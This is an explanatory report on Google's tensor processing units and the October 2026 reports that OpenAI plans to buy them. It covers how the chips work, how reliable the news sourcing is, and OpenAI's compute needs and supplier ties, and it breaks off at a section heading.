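# Google's reported plan to sell its AI chips to OpenAI, October 2026

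## What are Google's AI chips, and what does it mean to sell them?

On 27 October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, plans to buy AI chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with OpenAI's. The report relied on one unnamed source. The next day, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia* that no financial terms or other details were public.

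Google's AI chips are called tensor processing units, or TPUs. Google designs them almost solely for the arithmetic inside AI models and has used them in its own data centres since 2015. Most other AI companies run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are more general chips that come mainly from Nvidia. For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google. In April 2026 Google announced that it would also sell TPUs outright to selected customers, and OpenAI would become one of them if the reported plan goes ahead.

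### A grid of multipliers

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini are neural networks, which consist of many layers in sequence. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of stored numbers, called parameters, and passes the result on. A table of numbers is a matrix, and most of the computing in these models is matrix multiplication.

A chip takes much longer to fetch two numbers from memory than to multiply them. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, an ordinary processor (CPU) loads values, calculates and stores the result for every operation, so memory can limit its speed. A TPU avoids much of this memory access with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells wired directly to their neighbours. Each cell multiplies, adds and passes its result to the next cell.

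A grid of four cells is enough to show the method. Suppose a layer has four parameters, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and receives two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8). Matrix multiplication turns (5, 6) into 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34. It turns (7, 8) into 31 and 46.

Each cell in the grid holds one parameter. The first number of each pair enters the top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one step later. At every step, the numbers move one cell to the right. Each cell multiplies the number passing through it by its parameter, adds any sum from the cell above, and sends the total down.

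| Step | Top left (holds 1) | Top right (holds 2) | Bottom left (holds 3) | Bottom right (holds 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 6×3 + 5 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7×2 = 14 | 8×3 + 7 = **31** | 6×4 + 10 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 8×4 + 14 = **46** |

The four results leave the bottom of the grid after four steps. The chip has read eight numbers from memory, four parameters and four inputs. Fetching both numbers separately for each of the eight multiplications would have taken sixteen reads, plus more traffic to store and reload the partial sums. Here those sums (5, 7, 10 and 14) pass directly from one cell to the next. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* describes this as the design's crucial property, and it saves more memory traffic as the grid grows. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has grids of 256 by 256 cells, so each grid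 holds 65,536 multipliers, and the chip uses each input number in 256 multiplications after reading it once.

A GPU instead gets its speed from many arithmetic units working at once. Google Cloud puts the number at between 2,500 and 5,000, each of which still reads its numbers from small local memories and writes its results back. That arrangement suits graphics, physics simulations and many other jobs besides AI. Google's account slightly favours its own product, since Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have included small matrix-multiplying units since 2017 and these also reduce memory traffic. But a TPU devotes far more of its design to matrix multiplication. A systolic array can handle only operations in which the data flow in a fixed pattern, as *TPU Deep Dive* points out, so a TPU also has separate units for the steps between the multiplications.

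### Training, inference and the eighth generation

Companies use these chips for two jobs. The first is training, which builds a model by repeatedly processing text in enormous amounts, measuring how far each prediction misses, and adjusting the parameters slightly. The chip processes many pieces of text at once, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many multiplications. Training speed depends mostly on how fast chips can do arithmetic and exchange results.

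Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's parameters again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far. When the chips serve only one user, each parameter fetched from memory is used for just one multiplication and one addition, so the multipliers are idle most of the time. Serving many users together helps, as does having faster memory and more of it.

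Google long built general-purpose TPUs for both training and inference. For the eighth generation, announced on 22 April 2026, it made two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, traces the split to a forecast several years earlier that demand for inference would rise. He writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that each chip can also do the other's job, but less efficiently. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the published specifications.

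| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pre-training, the long first phase of training | Answering users, and the later phases of training |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of main memory | 6,528 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one tightly linked group | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 are active |

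A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. Dividing each chip's speed by its memory bandwidth shows that TPU 8t can perform about 1,900 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, and TPU 8i about 1,200. TPU 8i, the inference chip, trades some arithmetic speed for faster access to data. Its larger on-chip memory also speeds up access by holding more of the key-value cache right beside the multipliers.

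Google says a full group of TPU 8t chips reaches a peak of 121 exaflops (121,000 petaflops), nearly three times the 42.5 exaflops of an Ironwood group. Part of that gain comes from using less precise numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi credit the new 4-bit format with doubling the speed of the multiplier grids, so a model that needs 8-bit precision would improve by a factor closer to 1.4. Google also says performance per dollar is up to 2.7 times Ironwood's for large-scale training and up to 80% better for inference.

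Customers may have to wait for either chip. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed both as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest generation generally available. The same was true of two additions to the family that Vahdat (2026) announced on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. TPU 8i Max doubles the computing power and memory speed of TPU 8i, and TPU 8tx is for organisations that run models on sensitive data.

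### Why Google sells systems and not loose chips

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, are too large to fit on a single chip. TPU 8t has 216 GB of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB. Training needs several times that much memory for its working data. A single chip would also be too slow, since work that takes 9,600 chips a month would take one chip 800 years.

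The chips divide the model and the training data among themselves and must keep exchanging partial results. If the links between them are slow, expensive multipliers sit idle. In TPU 8t, each chip links directly to its neighbours in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are connected. This works well for ordinary training, where most messages travel a short way, but less well for "mixture of experts" models, which send each token to whichever part of the network handles it best, possibly on a distant chip. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate the longest trip for 1,024 chips in an 8 by 8 by 16 torus. A message never has to travel more than halfway round each ring, so the longest trip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. TPU 8i uses a different layout, which Google calls Boardfly, with more long-distance links that cut the longest trip to seven hops.

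Short links use copper and longer ones use light. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* that most networks turn light into electricity and back at each switch, while Google's optical switches save power by steering the beams with tiny mirrors instead. The mirrors can also redirect traffic around a broken machine. Something breaks often in a group of 9,600 chips, and Vahdat says the target is for TPU 8t to spend over 97% of its time on useful work. A wider network can connect more than 134,000 of these chips, and Google's software can spread one training run over more than a million.

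For these reasons, Google is selling TPU systems. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October 2026 that the product combines hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking. "We are selling much more than just a chip," he said (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The machines built around TPU 8t and TPU 8i also contain Google's own Axion processors, which prepare data and feed it to the TPUs. These machines need liquid cooling, and a buyer needs a building with suitable electricity and plumbing.

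Google relies on other companies to help design and manufacture its chips. Broadcom, an American chip company, has long helped turn Google's designs into finished chips. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, which charges what Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, call a hefty margin. MediaTek of Taiwan joined as a second design partner for the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, Broadcom worked on TPU 8t and MediaTek reportedly leads on TPU 8i. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the chips.

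### The cost of changing software

A company that has built its models on Nvidia's chips needs different software to run them on TPUs. AI developers write their models in a framework, a library that lets them describe a network in the Python programming language. The most widely used framework is PyTorch, and Google's own is JAX. Other software then turns the description into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's GPUs use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, along with a large stock of ready-made routines that programmers have tuned over many years. TPUs use a compiler called XLA, which takes in a whole computation, merges steps where it can and plans the use of memory.

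For a standard model, the framework hides most of this. Google has worked on PyTorch in particular. In April 2026 it released a preview of native support, promising that customers could bring existing models over unchanged, and by November it was offering an open-source package, TorchTPU, to do this. Code that goes beneath the framework is harder to move. Frontier companies write their own kernels, small programs designed to get the most performance from one type of chip, and a kernel for an Nvidia GPU does not run on a TPU. Engineers have to rewrite it, for instance in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels. They also have to divide the model to suit the new network, then check that the results still agree, because small differences in rounding can build up over a long training run.

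The hardware's value depends on how well they do this. Patel and colleagues say that, as a rule of thumb, Nvidia's GPUs reach 30% of their theoretical peak in training, and they blame much of the gap on software. In November 2025, before the new PyTorch support, they found the TPU software harder for outsiders to use than Nvidia's, partly because Google kept its best internal tools to itself. They urged Google to publish the source code of its TPU-specific compiler, but thought the problem was serious only for small or lazy customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had for example hired compiler experts from Google and could write its own kernels.

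Google's example of a successful move to its chips is Lightricks, a video software maker that rewrote its code in JAX to train a model with 13 billion parameters. Google Cloud reports that Lightricks then completed 40% more training steps a day. The account leaves out how many months of engineering the rewrite took, which is the most important figure for a company considering the same move. Most of the expense comes only once, though, because code that runs on Ironwood also runs on the eighth generation.

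### Three ways to get a TPU

According to Patel and colleagues, Google worked out in 2013 that using AI at any scale would force it to double its number of data centres, so it began developing a more efficient chip, the TPU. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, dates the first TPU to 2015, while Patel and colleagues say production began in 2016. Google first used the chips for its own products. A second generation, which could be linked across racks, followed in 2017, and Google began renting TPUs to its cloud customers in 2018.

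Customers still usually rent the chips. They reserve a "slice", a set of linked chips inside a larger group, and use it over the internet. Google owns the machines, houses them, and pays for power and repairs.

A buyer owns the TPU systems and installs them in its own data centre or a partner's. Such sales had begun to emerge by the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic agreed to take up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would rent 600,000 of them through Google Cloud for about $42 billion and buy the other 400,000 as finished racks for about $10 billion, with Broadcom as the direct seller. That works out at about $70,000 for each rented chip and $25,000 for each purchased one. The figures are not directly comparable because the rent also covers the building, electricity and upkeep for the length of the contract, which a buyer must arrange separately.

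Google announced direct sales of its TPUs on 29 April 2026. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that the company would begin delivering the chips to a select group of customers for use in their own data centres. His main example was trading firms, which wanted the chips on their own premises, and he said the same was true "in certain cases" of frontier AI labs. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi expected a small part of the revenue to arrive in late 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

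The remaining route is to lease TPUs from a third party that installs them in its own data centres. Oracle, a large cloud company, announced on 27 October 2026, the day of the OpenAI report, that it would begin deploying TPUs in 2027. Deutscher describes this as the first time Google has supplied the chips to another of the big cloud providers. Google has a similar agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure company. Customers who lease this way deal with Oracle or Crux AI, but the chips and the compiler that makes them useful still come from Google.

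## What exactly was reported, and how firm is it?

Three news organisations covered the planned purchase on 27 and 28 October 2026. Only two had their own source, and neither source described a signed contract. Nobody has published a price, a number of chips or a delivery date. OpenAI is not known to have announced that it will buy TPUs, although several later accounts suggest that it has.

### The reports of 27 and 28 October

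The Information first reported the plan in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*. It cited "a person familiar with the matter", whose name it withheld. It could not learn the financial terms or other details, and it wrote of what "any deal" would mean, which leaves open whether a deal exists.

Bloomberg followed with its own report, which the Deccan Chronicle carried as *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026). It also cited a person familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI intends to buy the chips and that the final terms of any deal "aren't yet known". The Information had not been able to learn the terms, which left open the possibility that the companies had already settled them. Bloomberg's wording suggests that they had not, though it could also mean only that this person had not seen the terms. The person asked for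 anonymity because the discussions were private, which also suggests that the companies were still talking. OpenAI and Google both declined to comment.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports*, repeated the original story without a source of its own. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters as well. Google did not reply immediately, but Reuters had asked outside business hours. Much of the later coverage repeats these three reports, and Constantin says her publication had not verified the story. Even when the story appears on a dozen websites, it still relies on the word of one or two people.

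Neither The Information nor Bloomberg indicates where its source works, so both may have spoken to the same person. Suppose, for illustration, that such a source is wrong one time in five. If two people learned of the plan separately, the chance that both are wrong is one in twenty-five. If the two newsrooms spoke to the same person, or to two colleagues who heard about the plan in the same meeting, the chance stays close to one in five. Even then, Bloomberg's report would add some support, because its editors found the source credible enough to run the story on their own authority, whereas Reuters only relayed it.

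Even two fully independent sources could establish only that, in late October, OpenAI intended to buy TPUs and was discussing it. Whether the discussions lead to a contract depends on price, delivery dates and perhaps what Nvidia offers in response, and no source could have known all that at the time. A source may also have had a self-interested reason to talk. OpenAI gains if Nvidia believes OpenAI has an alternative supplier, and Google gains from news of a famous customer just before Alphabet's quarterly results. There is no evidence of either motive here, and a self-interested leak can still be accurate.

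### Did OpenAI announce the purchase?

Some accounts described the plan as firmer than the reporting supports. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, wrote on 29 October that "OpenAI said it plans to buy Google's TPUs". OpenAI had not said this, and further down the same article, *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026), he correctly credits the claim to The Information. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google*, called the plan an "agreement" and described its financial arrangements as confidential. That implies that the two companies have agreed on those arrangements, which neither The Information nor Bloomberg reported.

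The boldest claim appeared on 2 November in the French publication LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* ("OpenAI's questionable idea of buying chips from Google Cloud", 2026). According to LeMagIT's summary, OpenAI has half-confirmed ("confirme à demi-mot") that it will follow its partner Oracle in putting TPUs into the data centres that serve its AI, to have more computing time to resell online.

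This would be valuable as the only evidence from OpenAI itself. But the summary names no spokesperson, document or date, and no known public statement by OpenAI fits the description. LeMagIT may have been referring to Oracle's announcement or an OpenAI job listing, either of which could be read as a hint. Unless a statement turns up, the claim deserves less weight than Bloomberg's report, which describes the kind of source it relied on and notes that OpenAI declined to comment.

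### Two reports from June 2025

Anonymous sources had linked OpenAI with Google before. Reuters published two such stories in June 2025, and they turned out differently.

An earlier single-source report about a cloud deal between the two companies proved correct. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI and Google had finalised the deal in May after months of discussions. OpenAI confirmed it publicly in July, about two months after the deal was finalised, by adding Google Cloud to the list of suppliers on its website, alongside Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025).

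The other story, from Reuters, was that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs. Soon afterwards, as Constantin recalls, OpenAI said it had no active plans to use them in its products. Both can be true, because a company can rent chips to test them without running its products on them. But the rental did not by itself show that OpenAI was changing suppliers. Parekh, who called the rental a "disturbance in the Force" at the time, now recalls that Nvidia "sprang into action" and that a new deal between Nvidia and OpenAI followed.

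The TPU story is the more useful guide to October 2026 because it shows how a report can be true and still mislead about scale. "Plans to buy" could describe an order of a few thousand chips for experiments or an order of a million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put OpenAI's commitments to Nvidia servers at roughly $600 billion through 2030, so OpenAI could remain mainly an Nvidia customer even after a very large TPU order.

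The report on the cloud deal proved correct, but that is only partly reassuring because its source described an agreement the companies had already concluded. The October 2026 sources described an intention, which a company can drop without telling anyone.

OpenAI quickly played down the TPU rental in 2025, but it has apparently issued no such correction this time. Its silence is weak evidence for the new reports. Nvidia is among its largest investors, so OpenAI had good reason to correct a story that was badly wrong, but companies usually say nothing in the middle of a negotiation.

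### The job listing and the models on Google Cloud

The best supporting evidence is an OpenAI job listing, reported by Parekh, for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its frontier models on TPUs, for both training and inference. Moving from Nvidia requires this costly software work. Parekh takes the listing as a sign that OpenAI is building a team to use TPUs rather than just trying them out.

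OpenAI advertised only one vacancy, but the mention of training suggests that the company expects to have a great many TPUs. A company can move inference to a new chip gradually, sending some users' questions to the new machines and the rest to the old ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, so an engineer who prepares OpenAI's models for training on TPUs would have little to do if the company expected to have only a few.

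This argument depends on Parekh's second-hand account of the listing's wording. Parekh doesn't quote the listing, link to it or date it, and seems to be the only person who has described it. OpenAI would also need the same engineer whether it bought TPUs, rented them from Google or leased them from somebody else. The listing therefore supports the idea that OpenAI will use TPUs seriously, but has no bearing on whether it will own any.

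In the week before the report, OpenAI said it would offer its frontier models to Google's business customers through Google Cloud. Reuters and Constantin both mention this as a sign of closer ties, but a company can easily sell its models through Google without buying Google's chips, or the reverse.

OpenAI had already arranged to sell its models through two other cloud providers in 2026. In April it agreed to offer them on Amazon's cloud. According to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), OpenAI expects to win more business customers if they can get its models from whichever cloud provider they already use. To gain this freedom, it gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI models when the two companies revised their pact. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle's customers could spend their existing cloud credits on its models and on Codex,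 its coding tool, without setting up a new purchasing process. Google Cloud was an obvious next step, and OpenAI would probably have taken it even without a chip purchase.

The announcement is therefore only weak evidence about hardware. OpenAI both uses Amazon's own AI chips and sells through Amazon's cloud, so the two kinds of business can go together. The announcement also shows that Google and OpenAI can sign contracts even though Gemini and ChatGPT compete, but their 2025 cloud deal had already shown that.

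### Oracle's announcement

Oracle has publicly confirmed its plan to offer TPUs, whereas the report that OpenAI plans to buy them relies on anonymous sourcing. At its AI World conference in Las Vegas on 27 October, Oracle (2026) announced that customers would be able to use the chips through its cloud service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). It plans to start offering access in 2027 and expand it over several years.

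The two companies divide the work, with Oracle providing the power, cooling and data-centre network. Deutscher reports that the chips in each group of TPUs will exchange data over the same copper and optical links that Google uses in its own buildings. Oracle's networking system, Acceleron, will connect the groups to the databases and storage that hold customers' data. It relies on a SmartNIC, a chip in each server that manages network traffic and keeps customers' data separate.

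Google's stated reason for the deal is that demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can house. Oracle's stated reason is to give customers a choice, and Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of OCI, said they would get "multiple leading AI compute architectures in one cloud". ServerNews' Russian-language report *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026) quotes him at greater length, saying that customers can pick the best hardware for each job on performance, throughput and cost. Oracle also plans to install very large chips from Cerebras, an American chip company, and Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom.

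EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) lists the deal's capacity, prices, locations, financial terms and TPU models as undisclosed. However, Parekh, citing Oracle's announcement, writes that Oracle will offer both TPU 8t and TPU 8i. The eighth generation would be the natural choice for a service that starts in 2027.

### Could OpenAI get its TPUs through Oracle?

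Parekh also cites The Information's report that Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google. The companies have not named these customers. Parekh notes that Oracle is a major cloud partner of OpenAI and invites readers to "connect the dots".

OpenAI fits the description. It has listed both Oracle and Google Cloud as suppliers since July 2025, and it already gets much of its computing from partners that run data centres, including Oracle. Alphabet's filing for the second quarter of 2026, as EconoTimes summarises it, describes TPU sales as agreements for systems on premises that customers "require or provide". If OpenAI bought TPUs directly, it would need somewhere to put them, and Oracle will be equipping data centres for these machines. Oracle also plans to install OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, so the two companies already work together closely on hardware.

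The main evidence against this theory is the wording of the reports. The Information and Bloomberg both wrote that OpenAI plans to buy chips, and Bloomberg named Google as the seller. If Oracle owned the TPUs and OpenAI paid to use them, OpenAI would be leasing them rather than buying them. The Information also covered Oracle's plan and treated Oracle as the buyer in that report, which suggests two separate orders.

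That argument is weaker because people in this business use the word "buy" loosely. According to Parekh, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing includes $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. A frontier AI company can evidently use an enormous number of TPUs without owning them, and someone describing such a deal to a reporter might well call it a purchase. OpenAI could also buy the systems from Google and pay Oracle to house and run them, in which case both reports would be literally correct.

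Besides Oracle, another possible partner is the investment firm Blackstone. Google is setting up a joint venture with Blackstone that plans to bring 500 megawatts of TPU capacity online in 2027. ServerNews suggests that the venture could start offering the chips before Oracle does.

The Oracle route is a reasonable guess, but there is no direct evidence for it. If OpenAI leases its TPUs from Oracle, Google's contract would be with Oracle, and the plan could go ahead without a contract between Google and OpenAI. Adding an OpenAI order to Oracle's would then count the same chips twice.

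### News since October

By early December 2026, more than five weeks after the first report, neither OpenAI nor Google appeared to have confirmed or denied the plan, and no terms had become public. This is not evidence that the talks have failed. In 2025, OpenAI added Google to its list of suppliers about two months after the companies agreed on their cloud deal, and Bloomberg's source in October 2026 did not describe an agreement.

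| | Documented | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchase | OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and Reuters | OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, according to one or two unnamed people | Whether a contract exists; price, volume and dates |
| OpenAI's use of TPUs | In 2025 OpenAI said it had no active plans to use them in its products | It began renting TPUs in 2025 and has since advertised for an engineer to fit its models to them | How much training or inference it would move to TPUs |
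| Oracle | Oracle will offer TPUs from 2027 | Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google | Whether OpenAI is one of those customers |
| Google Cloud | It has supplied OpenAI with computing since 2025 and is to offer OpenAI's models | | Whether those models will run on TPUs there |

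## Why would OpenAI buy chips from a competitor?

OpenAI has not said why it plans to buy the chips, so its motives have to be inferred from its situation. It needs several times more computing capacity in 2027 than it had in 2025, and Nvidia is due to supply most of the capacity it has arranged. Google's TPUs could give OpenAI capacity sooner, lower its costs, or help it negotiate better terms with Nvidia. The need for capacity is the best documented motive. The other two are plausible, but the evidence for them is often overstated.

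### How much compute OpenAI needs

AI companies measure computing capacity, or compute, by the electrical power their machines draw. By Nvidia's figures for its upcoming systems, one gigawatt (GW) runs about 350,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to an investor memo described in Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo, whose subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", gave a target of 30 GW by 2030.

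OpenAI's planned expansion is fastest at the start. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, OpenAI has to add about 10 GW in two years, or five times the capacity it had in 2025.

OpenAI already has contracts for much of this capacity. By the end of April 2026 it had signed for 10 GW in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). But a contract can precede a working data centre by years. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts (MW) because their gigawatt projects were lagging. It would take more than 30 such sites to make up one gigawatt, so OpenAI would have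 little reason to look for them if it had enough capacity for the coming months.

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* traces the shortage to suppliers who can't expand quickly. TSMC, which makes the chips, loses money on underused factories, so it is wary of building for customers who suddenly ask for a hundred times more. Makers of gas turbines for power stations face similar requests. Local opposition may add to the delay. Radar Digital, a minor outlet, reported in *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) that after the American elections of November 2026, OpenAI discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027.

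In August 2026, OpenAI also restored a cap on how much Plus subscribers could use Codex and ChatGPT Work in any five-hour period. The head of Codex wrote that the cap would "smoothen the load on our compute", 9to5Mac reported. This is modest evidence that OpenAI was short of compute, since he was describing peaks in demand and said the cap allowed OpenAI to keep the weekly allowance generous.

OpenAI's compute bill is very large for a company of its size. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) cites an unnamed person for the $600 billion plan, which assumes that yearly revenue will reach $280 billion by 2030. Revenue would have to grow by about 85% a year for five years to get there from $13 billion in 2025.

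### The suppliers it already has

TPUs would join a long list of chips.

| Supplier | What OpenAI has arranged | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 GW of existing and planned commitments through 2030, possibly rising to 16 GW | Letter of intent September 2025; current figure August 2026 |
| AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs | 6 GW over several years | October 2025 |
| AMD, through the cloud company TensorWave | 457 MW for six years | November 2026 |
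| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud computing over seven years, on Nvidia GPUs | November 2025 |
| Amazon | 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip | February 2026 |
| Cerebras | 750 MW for inference | January 2026 |
| Broadcom | Jalapeño, OpenAI's own inference chip, at gigawatt scale | Unveiled June 2026; first use due by the end of 2026 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. For example, Amazon's $38 billion contract provides Nvidia GPUs, and the TensorWave capacity may count towards AMD's 6 GW. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that agreement less than three weeks after the news about TPUs, so OpenAI was still adding capacity from other suppliers.

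Jalapeño matters most for the TPU plan because it would do some of the same work as TPUs. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip team, worked on TPUs at Google, according to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026) by the Chinese news agency 财联社. When OpenAI unveiled the chip on 24 June 2026, it said early tests showed substantially better performance per watt than the best existing chips, but it gave no figure. It also said the chip had gone from design to production in nine months. ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) specifies that the nine months ran from first design to tape-out, when engineers send a finished design to the factory, which comes before test chips, corrections and mass production.

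Jalapeño appears to be on schedule, but nobody has shown that it is in use. In June, samples were running in the laboratory at their intended speed and power. In late October, 财联社 still expected the first deployment before the end of the year. By early December, OpenAI and Broadcom appeared to have announced neither a first deployment nor a delay. A first batch would be enough to meet the deadline, but a gigawatt of chips could take much longer.

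### What ties OpenAI to Nvidia

Nvidia is OpenAI's main supplier, one of its investors and, since August 2026, a guarantor of its rent.

Nvidia originally planned a much larger investment. On 22 September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. A letter of intent is usually not binding. In February 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was close to finalising an investment of $30 billion. Nvidia added $31 billion, net, to its holdings in mostly private companies in the six months to July, according to its accounts, but that total covers all of those companies together. Parekh puts the amount invested in OpenAI at "tens of billions".

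The guarantee is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer whose investors include OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank, will build and own the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. Landlords and lenders want assurance that a tenant can pay for that long, which OpenAI's credit rating can't provide, so Nvidia agreed to cover defined parts of the lease and power payments if OpenAI defaults.

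According to Nvidia's quarterly filing of 26 August (Nvidia, 2026), the guarantees are capped at $105 billion and cover about 4.25 GW in nine phases, each generally taking effect when its lease begins. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia first considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). It now has an option to support roughly another 3.8 GW.

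In return, Nvidia will be the exclusive provider of AI computing at the site, according to its press release of 17 August (Nvidia, 2026). The filing adds "subject to limited exceptions" but doesn't list them. OpenAI is to use 8 GW in Ohio, more than a quarter of its target for 2030, and will have to put almost all of its TPUs elsewhere.

The figure of roughly $600 billion for Nvidia servers through 2030 comes from Nvidia's blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Parekh and others describe it as money OpenAI has committed to spend, but Nvidia describes it more cautiously. Nvidia puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW, says this could grow to 16 GW if Nvidia extends the Ohio arrangement, and then values the "opportunity" at roughly $600 billion.

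Nvidia's own prices suggest that the $600 billion figure is for 16 GW rather than 12 GW. The post values each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 GW in Ohio at $150 billion to $200 billion, which Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* converts to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, 12 GW would cost $420 billion to $565 billion, and 16 GW would cost $565 billion to $750 billion. Reaching 16 GW would require Nvidia to use an option that it had not yet taken up in August.

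The figure is also about the same as the $600 billion that Reuters' source gave for all of OpenAI's compute spending through 2030. That would leave nothing for AMD, Amazon or anyone else, but the two sums probably measure different things. Nvidia counts the full value of its equipment. Cloud companies buy much of that equipment and rent it to OpenAI, which pays gradually, partly after 2030. Capacity, a trade publication, says OpenAI's figure also leaves out some of its earlier commitments. OpenAI may therefore still have considerable room to choose other chips, despite its close ties to Nvidia.

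### Would TPUs bring capacity sooner?

Bloomberg's report in the Deccan Chronicle describes the purchase as part of a "multipronged bid to quickly add more AI processing power". Google's direct TPU sales are due mostly in 2027, when OpenAI's forecast calls for the biggest increase. The Ohio project can't contribute that year because its first 800 MW is due in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

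Buying TPUs would give OpenAI a claim on the manufacturing capacity and memory that Google has reserved, though it wouldn't increase the world's supply of chips in the short run. TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and both need the same scarce kind of fast memory. A claim on Google's share could be valuable because Nvidia is reserving a great deal for itself and its customers. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers, mostly for memory and manufacturing, rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026. A company that buys only from Nvidia has to wait its turn with Nvidia's other customers, however many TPUs are made.

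OpenAI would have difficulty finding somewhere to put the TPUs. The search for 20 MW sites suggests that it is short of space and power for any kind of chip. Buying TPUs for a site that could have taken GPUs would save time only if the TPUs arrived first. Some of the companies that usually house OpenAI's chips may also be unwilling to take TPUs. Patel and colleagues observed in 2025 that Nvidia-backed specialist cloud companies, including OpenAI's supplier CoreWeave, had a strong incentive to keep TPUs out of their data centres.

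The purchase would therefore help OpenAI most if it came with somewhere to install the chips, through Oracle, Google's venture with Blackstone or another operator. If it did, quick supply would be the most convincing reason to buy them.

### Would TPUs do the same work for less?

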